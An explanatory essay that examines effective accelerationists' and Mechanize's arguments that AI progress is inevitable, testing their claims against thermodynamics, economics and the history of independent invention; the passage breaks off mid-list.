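# Effective accelerationists' inevitability arguments for speeding up AI development

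## Who says AI progress is inevitable, and what they mean

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and urges faster development of technology, especially artificial intelligence. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists call people who obstruct progress "decels", and Fortune (2023) noted that their favourite targets include those who want to slow AI down for safety reasons. They make the familiar argument that new technology makes people richer and healthier, so more of it sooner is better. They also argue that physics, or the market, pushes technology forward more strongly than any government can resist, so attempts to hold AI back will fail or do damage. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco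 company that wants to automate all valuable work, reach a similar conclusion from the history of invention.

"Inevitable" can mean several things in such arguments. The claim that machines will replace human workers at some point in the next few centuries is much easier to defend than the claim that nothing anyone does now affects when or how that happens.

### Three texts and their authors

Guillaume Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google before he co-founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) put Extropic's seed funding at about $14 million. Verdon promoted e/acc under the name Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. In July 2022 he and another pseudonymous poster, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short remarks. It starts with an idea from thermodynamics called dissipative adaptation, the physicist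 Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an outside energy source tends towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy reliably. Verdon and bayeslord move from there to life, intelligence, companies and states, and finally to capitalism, which they call "a form of intelligence". In a footnote, they credit that last idea to Nick Land, the British philosopher whose writing they treat as the founding text of accelerationism. Verdon is the movement's best-known voice, but he and bayeslord also refer readers to an earlier "original post" by someone called Swarthy.

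*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and uses it to describe how markets and technology feed each other's growth. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints". Beff Jezos and bayeslord are the first two names, and Land appears further down, along with Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has a financial stake in AI progress. In June 2026 it co-led a $200 million seed round for Mirendil, a startup that builds AI to speed up AI research, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *估值68亿！前Anthropic员工拿下融资，英伟达投了* (2026).

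The third text is the most recent and the most confident. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI and robots will replace human labour in virtually every job, whatever anyone decides. In 2025 the three founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces, tests and grading systems that AI developers use to train and evaluate their models, so far mostly for programming. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that the company raised $9.1 million in 2026 from investors including Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Google was by then discussing paying around $1.5 billion to license the technology and hire some of the staff, who numbered 35 in total according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Google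 completed the hiring deal by September, though the final price is unclear. Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and Mechanize carries on under a new chief executive, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting.

All the named authors stood to gain from faster AI when they wrote. That is a reason to check their premises carefully, but it does not settle whether the premises are true, and a reader should probably not make much of it. The Mechanize founders may well have started the company because they already believed the argument. People on the other side have interests too. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) quote Andreessen calling some AI pessimists "self-interested opportunists" who hope for regulation that shuts out competitors.

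Mechanize has different origins from the movement. Its founders had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit Besiroglu co-founded that studies trends in AI, and their essay mentions neither e/acc nor thermodynamics. When Besiroglu announced the company, Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called him "a traitor", Fortune reported. Nobody had reason to call Verdon a traitor, but Elmore evidently thought Besiroglu had been on her side, or should have been.

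These writers also disagree about what is coming. Andreessen believes that technology increases the need for human work and that "job growth can continue forever". Barnett and his co-founders expect AI to assist workers for a while and then replace nearly all of them. Verdon and bayeslord write about a more distant future. They profess no particular allegiance to biological life and think intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. At most one of the first two predictions about jobs can be right, which makes it hard to count the three texts as independent evidence for one inevitable future.

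### Technological determinism

These arguments belong to a family of views that scholars have long called technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society's choices shape technology. A person can accept one of these two claims without the other. Someone might think that inventors had little choice about the order in which they found things, but that societies then put the same inventions to very different uses. Someone else might think that people choose freely what to build but then have to live with it, as in American cities that spread out around the car, where it is now hard to go back to walking. Arguments for the inevitability of AI rely mostly on the first claim, that technology develops by its own logic.

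Few academics call themselves technological determinists. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on determinism before going to work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described its bad reputation in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had treated technology as a force with a direction of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied the history in detail and found no such force, only people with interests and ideas, rival designs and many dead ends. Nothing had predetermined the design of the bicycle, for example. By the time Dafoe was a graduate student, his department regarded determinism as a straw man that no serious person believed.

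Dafoe thinks the constructivists were answering a different question. History is full of choices up close, but over decades or centuries some trends hardly seem to respond to anyone's choices, such as the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He explains how both can be true by replacing the mysterious force with competition between groups. He describes a new technology as opening a door, and says military and economic rivalry "forces us through". When one group adopts the technology and gains an advantage, the others either adopt it too or lose resources to that group. People carry out every step of this process, but it can happen without any of them wanting the result.

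This version is much easier to test than Mumford's or Ellul's because it applies only when rivalry is strong and the advantage is large and comes soon enough to matter. It also leaves room for a good deal of human influence. In the same interview, Dafoe raised the constructivists' complaint that talking about AI's arrival as foreordained robs citizens of the power to imagine something else. He answered that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of where their efforts will have lasting effects and where the system will limit them. Dafoe took this as a reason to advise the heads of an AI company, since he thought a lot depends on a few individuals at pivotal moments.

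### Arrival, timing and form

A development can be inevitable in its arrival, its timing or its form. Suppose a fast-growing town has no supermarket. Some chain will almost certainly open one eventually, and the council could hardly keep every chain out for good, so the arrival is inevitable. The council may still have plenty of say over whether the shop opens next spring or in fifteen years. If the chains would build at their own pace whatever the planners did, the timing is inevitable too. The form is inevitable if nobody can much change whether the town gets a small shop on the high street or a warehouse by the ring road, or whether the bus route comes before or after it.

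Inevitable arrival is the claim that someone will build a technology sooner or later, whatever anyone does now. Inevitable timing is the claim that nobody can much change when it arrives. Inevitable form is the claim that nobody can much change what kind of technology people build, or in what order. Inevitable arrival on its own is the weakest claim. A council that accepts it concedes very little, since it may still be able to choose the date and the site.

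Verdon and bayeslord never quite say that higher forms of intelligence are certain to arrive. They say that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, and that higher forms of intelligence will be "statistically favored", which are claims about probability. They also warn that trying to hold civilisation in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure", which would be an odd warning if success were certain. They clearly think the timing can change, since they say that over-regulation slows progress and that one goal of e/acc is to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". Their view of what form the outcome will take is less clear. They think society is too chaotic for anyone to steer accurately from the top, which doesn't mean the outcome is already fixed, and they want as much variety and experiment as possible because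 nobody knows beforehand what will work.

Andreessen is the least consistent of the three, and on balance he is hardly an inevitabilist. He believes that the upward spiral of markets and technology "never ends", but a few lines later he calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants this propulsion "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's thesis that technological advances feed on themselves and so come faster and faster, though a law of nature would not need anyone to ensure its fulfilment. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that everyone therefore shares responsibility for it. Andreessen is also sure that ideas can stop a technology, because he thinks bad ones "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. The kindest reading seems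 to be that the unending spiral is rhetoric and the rest is his considered view.

Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders mean "inevitable" literally. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and write that it will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. On this view, both the arrival of a technology and its form are inevitable. They apply this mainly to the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them, which they call "a false choice". They are more cautious about timing, and concede that bans and other barriers can delay a technology, though they "only delay the inevitable". They think the possible delay is limited because inventions tend to follow quickly once the earlier discoveries are in place. They also argue that developers are replaceable, so if one company holds back, another will do the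 same work at about the same time.

| | Arrival | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Probable; physics favours it | Open to change | Nobody can steer it accurately, but nothing fixes it in advance |
| Andreessen | The spiral "never ends", yet people must keep it going | Open to change | Open to change |
| Barnett and colleagues | Fixed | Barriers can delay it | Fixed, roughly |

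No entry in the middle column could be "fixed", because all these authors ask their readers to help speed up AI development, and nobody can speed up an event whose date no one can influence.

Writers on AI progress differ in how certain they are as well as in what they predict. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide believers in transformative AI into a strong camp, which considers the transformation inevitable, and a weak camp, which considers it likely. Their example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose forecast was conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Verdon and bayeslord write like the weak camp when they discuss probabilities and like the strong camp when they discuss the "will of the universe". Barnett and his co-founders combine both positions in one sentence when they write that AIs which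 fully replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". Because they call the competitive advantage only likely, it can make the creation of these AIs likely at most, not inevitable.

More broadly, Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over forecasts of this kind are basically disagreements about history, and that knowing how the models work does not resolve them. This kind of argument is older than the models. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would approach a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence partly on steadily accelerating progress and partly on the human desire for competitive advantage. Andreessen relies on accelerating progress,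 and the Mechanize founders rely on competition. Verdon and bayeslord are closer to Kurzweil, who traced his law of acceleration back to the Big Bang and called the result "destiny". Fisher and Severini add that the belief can be self-reinforcing, because people who are convinced that transformative AI is coming have a reason to race to build it first.

### The argument in outline

For all their differences, the three texts share a skeleton:

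1. Forces stronger than policy drive technological progress.
2. Trying to slow it is therefore futile or harmful.
3. So people should speed it up.

These writers argue for each step differently. In the first, Verdon and bayeslord say the driving force is thermodynamics working through markets, Andreessen says it is the techno-capital machine, and Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders say it is physical constraints and economic incentives. In the second, Verdon and bayeslord argue that central control cannot work and that a society that tries it will lose out in the long run to more adaptable ones. Andreessen argues almost entirely from harm, citing the lives that slower AI would fail to save. The Mechanize founders argue both that barriers cannot stop full automation and that delay would postpone its benefits. In the third, Verdon and bayeslord appeal to the direction in which they think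 the universe already tends, Andreessen to a duty to build, and the Mechanize founders to the medical cures and material abundance they expect from full automation.

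## Does thermodynamics favour ever more intelligence?

The remarks in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* come in no strict order, but Verdon and bayeslord's argument from physics seems to be this:

1. Matter driven by an outside energy source adapts so as to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this adaptation.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.
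4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help such civilisations grow.

Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, like the charge in a phone battery. As the phone runs, all of that energy ends up as heat in the room, where it can no longer power a phone. This loss of useful energy as heat is called dissipation, and it increases entropy. Entropy measures disorder, or more exactly how many arrangements of a thing's atoms would look the same from outside. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy practically never falls. Living things can stay orderly because they take in free energy, as food or sunlight, and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings.

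In 2026 Verdon updated the argument on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, putting more weight on persistence. He argues that anything that lasts must predict its surroundings well enough to avoid destruction, and that a more complex world requires more intelligence and more free energy. He draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, although Friston's "free energy" is a statistical measure related to surprise, which organisms keep low, and not the fuel they burn. Verdon thinks the two are linked. He also sounds surer than he did in 2022, when he and bayeslord wrote about what physics makes likely. He told Hsu that progress is "inevitable" and tied it to the "generalized second law of thermodynamics".

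### What the physics shows

The first premise comes from *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* by Perunov, Marsland and England (2014). They asked why a collection of particles ends up in one arrangement and not another. The particles sit in surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside force keeps doing work on them, roughly as sunlight does on a pond.

They began with a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks. Imagine filming every particle and then playing the film backwards. Crooks's relation gives the odds of the backward film happening for real, if the outside force also runs in reverse:

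P(backward) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the heat that the forward process releases into the surroundings, divided by their temperature, in units that make it a plain number. If ΔS is 0, the two films are equally likely. If ΔS is 10, the backward film is about 22,000 times less likely. ΔS is vastly larger for a ball rolling to a stop on a carpet, which is why nobody sees a carpet cool slightly and set a ball rolling.

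So processes that dissipate a lot are hard to undo. That alone doesn't settle which of two different processes will happen in the first place. To find out, Perunov and colleagues compared two outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same start in the same time. With some simplifying assumptions, they got:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = ln [Ω(A) / Ω(B)] + ln [R(A) / R(B)] + [Ψ(A) − Ψ(B)] − [Φ(A) − Φ(B)]

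If the right-hand side is positive, A is more likely than B. It has four terms:

- Ω is the size of the outcome, meaning how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome. Bigger outcomes are likelier, as a shuffled pack of cards is usually a jumble.
- R is the chance of running back from the outcome to the start. Oddly, an outcome that is easier to undo is also likelier, because a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions. This term therefore measures how easy the outcome is to reach.
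- Ψ is the average dissipation on the way to the outcome. More dissipation makes it likelier.
- Φ reflects how much that dissipation fluctuates from one route to another. Larger fluctuations make the outcome less likely.

If outcomes A and B match in everything except that A dissipates 5 more units, A is about 150 times as likely as B. This is the sort of exponential advantage that Verdon and bayeslord have in mind. But if A is also harder to reach, so that its second term is lower by 8, the total difference is −3 and B is about 20 times as likely as A, even though A still dissipates more. Extra dissipation is certain to favour an outcome only if the other terms are equal.

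Perunov and colleagues acknowledge this, and their worked example shows how much effort it takes to make the other terms equal. They put a single particle in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal barriers on either side. Then they made the energy of the left-hand position oscillate, together with the barrier between it and the middle, so that returning from the left was always exactly as hard as returning from the right. The particle was then more likely to hop left, and it gave off extra heat when it did. They call the set-up a contrivance, which is reasonable for an example, but the barriers civilisations face aren't matched in this way.

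If the result is right, it may still help to explain how something like adaptation began before there was life. Some arrangements of matter absorb much more energy from a given force than others, just as a swing gains height only from pushes that match its rhythm. Matter driven by such a force can therefore drift towards arrangements that look fitted to their environment, without anything reproducing or competing.

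This falls far short of a law of maximum dissipation. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes, much as Verdon does, that a tendency to produce entropy as fast as possible drives civilisations up the Kardashev scale. Verdon also measures progress by this scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II the whole output of its star, and a Type III that of its galaxy. Perunov and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that the most likely outcome is the one with the highest average dissipation, because high fluctuations can cancel the advantage. For instance, heat that a system gives off while cycling through the same states adds equally to Ψ and Φ, so it has no effect on which outcome is most likely.

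### Order that dissipates less

The heat in the formula is also the heat released as matter changes from one arrangement to another, and the final arrangement may absorb very little energy. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and describes a simulation of a toy chemical system by Kachman, Owen and England himself. Absorbing work allowed the system to change irreversibly, but it ended in states that could absorb less work than the earlier ones.

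Werlang, Matos and colleagues (2022) also found the same thing in very simple systems. In *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems*, they calculated what happens when steady light falls on quantum systems with three energy levels. With one arrangement of the levels, the system absorbed light for a while and then settled into a state that absorbed hardly any more. With another, it kept absorbing and releasing energy at a high rate. Both end states are unusual and would not arise if the system were left alone, so both count as self-organised. Which one the system reached depended on how its levels were arranged.

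A recent study of colloids, tiny particles suspended in a fluid, is even more awkward for Verdon. *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (Du, Cao and Hou, 2026) reports simulations of self-propelled particles that can form ordered groups of three, or trimers. Under one set of conditions, the particles stayed mostly disordered without intervention, with a trimer yield of about 0.1. Dissipation dropped whenever trimers began to form. When the researchers repeatedly copied the runs that dissipated little and discarded those that dissipated a lot, the yield rose to about 0.7. Favouring high dissipation instead suppressed the trimers.

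Under different conditions the same particles could form either trimers or stripes, and this time the stripes dissipated more. Out of 100 runs with no steering, 51 ended in stripes and 49 in trimers, so predicting the outcome from dissipation alone would have worked no better than chance. This doesn't contradict the formula, because its other terms can offset the difference in dissipation. The researchers themselves did the later steering towards one pattern or the other.

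Intelligence in particular may depend on wasting little energy. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation*, points out that the heat a system wastes while extracting work sets an upper limit on how much information with no predictive value it carries about its environment. The ability to process information well therefore seems to go with efficiency, whereas complex structures in general can arise because they help to dissipate free energy. These two pressures may work together in living things, but Verdon's first premise includes only the pressure to dissipate energy.

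### From particles to civilisations

Even if dissipation usually favours lifelike order, Verdon still needs the theory to work for planets and civilisations. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer dr_s accepts England's derivation and asks what anyone could predict with it. Ordinary thermodynamics is powerful because it lets people ignore detail. For example, the energy entering a human body must equal the energy leaving it plus whatever the body stores, and people can know this without understanding how the body works. The formula for dissipative adaptation doesn't let them ignore detail in this way, because working out its terms for a whole planet would require knowing the planet's chemistry, its biology and a great deal else.

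The term for how easily an outcome can be reached is especially troublesome. One commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* thought that it could easily outweigh dissipation and that nobody could feasibly estimate it for a complicated system. Perunov and colleagues had raised the same worry about their own equation. Finding the exact chances of reversal requires knowing the rates of all the possible changes, and someone who knew those could just simulate the system.

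The theory also requires an outside source of energy. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole doesn't have one, so dr_s concludes that it can only run down towards equilibrium. This is a good objection to claims about what "the universe" favours, but a fairly narrow one. The Earth gets energy from the Sun, as any planet near a star does from its star, so Verdon could keep most of his argument if he stopped applying it to the universe as a whole.

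The Earth is a harder problem for Verdon. It absorbs sunlight and sends the same amount of energy back into space as heat, and it would do so without life. Plants store some of the energy for a while, and animals eat the plants, but it all ends up as heat. The total can shift a little, since a dark forest reflects less light than pale sand. Burning coal and oil only releases sunlight that plants stored long ago. Verdon's best example is probably nuclear power, which releases energy that might otherwise have stayed in uranium. But people first managed that in the 1940s, too late to explain how intelligence arose.

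A planet can dissipate plenty of energy without any help from living things, as lifeless Mercury does. Its radius is about 0.38 of the Earth's, so the disc it presents to the Sun has about 0.38² = 0.14 of the Earth's area. Sunlight there is between 4.6 and 10.6 times as strong as at the Earth, depending on where Mercury is in its orbit. Mercury therefore receives between 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight as the Earth, and it turns roughly as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does. This doesn't refute England, because the formula compares two outcomes for one system, not two planets.

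Anyone who wanted to maximise entropy would build black holes. dr_s cites estimates that supermassive black holes have more than 10^20 times as much entropy as all the stars. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so each kilogram dropped in adds entropy roughly in proportion to the mass already there. dr_s compares feeding nutrients to bacteria with throwing the same nutrients into a black hole, and finds that any realistic black hole formed from a star produces more entropy, however long the bacteria keep dividing.

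Verdon could reply that he doesn't value entropy for its own sake. He told Manifold that what matters is free energy captured and used for the "sustenance and growth" of civilisation, and a black hole doesn't sustain anything. This goal is much more attractive, but it no longer follows from the physics. The formula favours outcomes reached through reliable dissipation, whether or not that dissipation is useful to anyone.

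The Kardashev scale has a similar fault. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that it gives the same rating to a civilisation that wastes its power and to one that uses the same power for sophisticated computing. The record of human energy use also doesn't show a clear path up the scale, since the data fit steady growth about as well as exponential growth. If growth is steady, reaching Type II would take an extremely long time, even by cosmic standards.

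England did derive a "generalized second law", which Marsh sets out. It puts a minimum on the entropy that an irreversible change must produce, and the minimum is higher for changes that are harder to reverse. The law limits what can happen, but it doesn't make anything produce more entropy than the minimum, and a stagnant society obeys it just as strictly as a growing one.

Verdon seems to accept that progress can fail. He told Hsu "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", but in the same interview he described a world government that controls all AI, stifles progress and leaves the Earth defenceless against an asteroid. He also said that "the world is way more steerable than you think", and that things would have gone badly if nobody had campaigned against AI regulation. If progress can fail and people can steer the world, physics makes neither the arrival of higher intelligence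 nor its timing inevitable, and people's reasons for accelerating must come from something other than physics.

### From "favoured" to "good"

Even if thermodynamics did favour larger and smarter civilisations, that alone would not be a reason to want them. A description of how the world is can't establish what anyone ought to do unless it is combined with some claim about what is good, a difficulty philosophers call the is-ought gap. For a long time a great many infants died of natural causes, as dr_s notes, and people were right to resist this. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. dr_s adds that if people have a choice in the matter, the universe's preference can't be very strong, since someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity.

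Verdon thinks free energy capture is a better measure of progress than happiness because physicists can define it objectively, whereas he says suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. He regards pleasure and pain as rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and thinks people who maximise pleasure will end up playing slot machines and taking drugs. He therefore thinks it would be better to aim directly at survival, or more broadly at the persistence of civilisation.

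This doesn't show that persistence is good. The mass of a planet is objective too, and nobody thinks heavier planets are better. Pain may well have evolved as a warning, but that doesn't mean it matters only as a warning. A patient with an incurable but harmless condition still has good reason to want painkillers. Verdon's own judgements also go beyond persistence. He says he would "rather die" than let a totalitarian AI state come about, and he wants to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. Both views are decent, but they are hard to derive from a theory that judges things by how long they last.

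Even if evolution or thermodynamics favoured the best replicator, dr_s sees no guarantee that it would be anything like us. It could instead be a "mindless paperclipper", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Verdon and bayeslord reply that there is "no need to worry" about such "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They think consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

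Verdon and bayeslord give no evidence that conscious systems would outcompete unconscious ones. Consciousness would have to provide some advantage that unconscious processing can't match, and nobody knows whether it does. Their own examples count against the claim, since they describe companies and states as higher organisms that compete successfully for resources, yet few people think a company feels anything. Even if they are right, they haven't shown that the future would be kind, because a conscious winner could still be cruel, just as plenty of conscious animals eat one another.

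Their other reply is that attachment to the human form is parochial. In the *Notes* they compare it to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and in 2026 Verdon likened complaints about his views to yelling at Galileo. They add that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been afraid of being succeeded. This has some merit, because if a machine could think and feel as people do, it would be hard to justify ignoring its interests just because it runs on silicon. But wanting your grandchildren to have a future isn't a factual mistake like the one Galileo's critics made about astronomy, and it doesn't require believing that humans are the centre of the universe.

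Verdon doesn't say that people have to disappear. He told Manifold that humans might change their own genes with AI's help, merge with machines or live alongside them, and he expects all of these to happen. He thinks those who choose to stay as they are will gradually lose out, and he sums up the choice as "accelerate or die". This prediction concerns competition between people, companies and countries, and it could be true even if everything he says about thermodynamics is false.

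## Do markets and history fix which technologies are built?

Effective accelerationists also argue from economics and evolutionary biology, and this part of their case doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

### Markets against planners

Andreessen starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Knowledge of what people want and what things cost to make is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no central office could collect it all. Prices convey it instead. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and plumbers switch to plastic pipes without anyone ordering them to. Andreessen adds that human wants are endless, so when technology makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which gives entrepreneurs a reason to invent it. Combining this with Kurzweil's accelerating returns, he sees no point at which the process has to stop.

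In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, by which natural selection improves a population faster when its members differ more. In the simplest case, where offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the rule for one generation is:

change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness

Fitness here is the factor by which a group grows. Suppose half of a country's firms stay the same size each year (fitness 1.0) and half grow by 20% (fitness 1.2). The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.009 in a year, because the growing firms now make up more of the economy. If every firm grew by 10%, the average would stay at 1.1. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that over-regulation slows progress by suppressing variety.

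The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than effective accelerationists want. It counts anything that grows as fit, including a firm that grows by dumping its waste in a river. Rules can also vary, and a footnote to the *Notes* supports a world of competing states with different systems of government. A country that regulated AI strictly would add to that variety. The theorem is therefore a better argument against a single rule for the whole world than against any particular country's rules.

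Verdon and bayeslord also give practical reasons why regulators fail. Officials work from crude models of society and get incomplete information that degrades on its way up the hierarchy. These are decent reasons to prefer markets to planners for finding good uses of an invention, but they don't show that the invention is inevitable. Blocking one product takes very little knowledge compared with running an economy. A council can refuse permission for a supermarket, for example, without knowing which shops its town needs.

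Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. Andreessen takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropic, but it also means that the profit from a valuable technology can be too small to get it built. An invention worth $1 billion to the world might earn its creator $20 million, and if it costs $50 million to develop, companies have no financial reason to build it.

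Hayek's argument is hard to reconcile with Mechanize's. If nobody can know in advance what a market will discover, nobody can know that it will discover full automation. Verdon and bayeslord can accept this uncertainty, but the Mechanize founders need separate evidence for their prediction of full automation.

### Inventions that arrive more than once

Barnett and colleagues picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before somebody had learned to grind lenses. They think people discover this tree rather than design it, and their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same invention independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing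 a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain apparently first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance. Mechanize's founders adopt only the first of these conclusions.

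A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy in New Things Under the Sun, looks for actual rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which suggests a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, about 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents the rate was only about 0.02%. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54%, so the world could wait a long time for a typical discovery if its discoverer gave up.

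But important ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examined about 190 important inventions from between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had tried to make the invention or had described a workable version, and in 72 of those, more than one had succeeded or come close. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not. This seems about right, and Mechanize's founders can fairly say that AI belongs to the trunk, since so many people can see that it matters.

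Even for the trunk, multiple discovery shows only that individual inventors are replaceable. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, for the same customers. If one of them had died in childhood, the other would probably have introduced the telephone in America, but a law against telephones would have stopped them both. Potter's list also can't include technologies that people could have invented but didn't.

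We can learn more about whole societies from periods when they lost touch with each other. During the First World War, according to New Things Under the Sun, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But the arrival of Soviet mathematics didn't much change how many papers American mathematicians wrote or how often others cited those papers. Perhaps the most important ideas had already spread between the two sides, or both sides had found them independently.

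Mechanize's founders give one example from AI itself, OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train it became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That gap is short, but the example doesn't show why enough chips had to be available in 2020. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago points to decisions on the way to today's AI that profit alone doesn't explain well. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Without these decisions, GPT-4 might have come later, though nobody can say by how much.

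### The Aztecs and the wheel

The ancestors of the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. Yet Barnett and colleagues note that both peoples had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, the concept of zero, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently.

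The wheel is an awkward example. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but, as Drago points out, didn't use them for transport, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The historians may still be partly right, since a cart is much more useful behind an ox. Whatever the reason, Mesoamericans discovered the wheel but didn't use it for what now looks like its most obvious purpose.

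Knowledge can also disappear, as the recipe for Roman concrete did for nearly two thousand years. The same invention can have very different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters where Europeans needed a few dozen letters, and printing transformed Europe much faster.

### Where people have held back

Later in their essay, Barnett and colleagues defend a narrower claim. They expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it.

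Nuclear weapons are the best case for inevitability, since they are far more powerful than any alternative and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But only nine countries have them, with about 12,187 warheads between them, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). Some of the others could build a bomb and have chosen not to, often because an ally's weapons protect them. This restraint is under strain. DW reports that Finland and Sweden, which used to support nuclear disarmament, have changed their nuclear policies drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and they joined NATO. So the bomb is good evidence that a powerful technology will inevitably arrive, but the number of countries that have it depends heavily on politics. Limiting that number helps little if a technology endangers everyone as soon as one country builds it, as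 many safety critics fear AI will.

The history of encryption also supports Mechanize's argument. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for officials. The effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. But that software already existed, and anyone could copy it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators find it much easier to prevent innovation than to stop the spread of something that exists, because those who copy it already have the designs and can see the benefits. AI could fit either case. Training the most powerful models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, so regulators might be able to prevent it, but a finished model is a file that people can copy.

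AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has also looked for valuable technologies that people held back from. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three:

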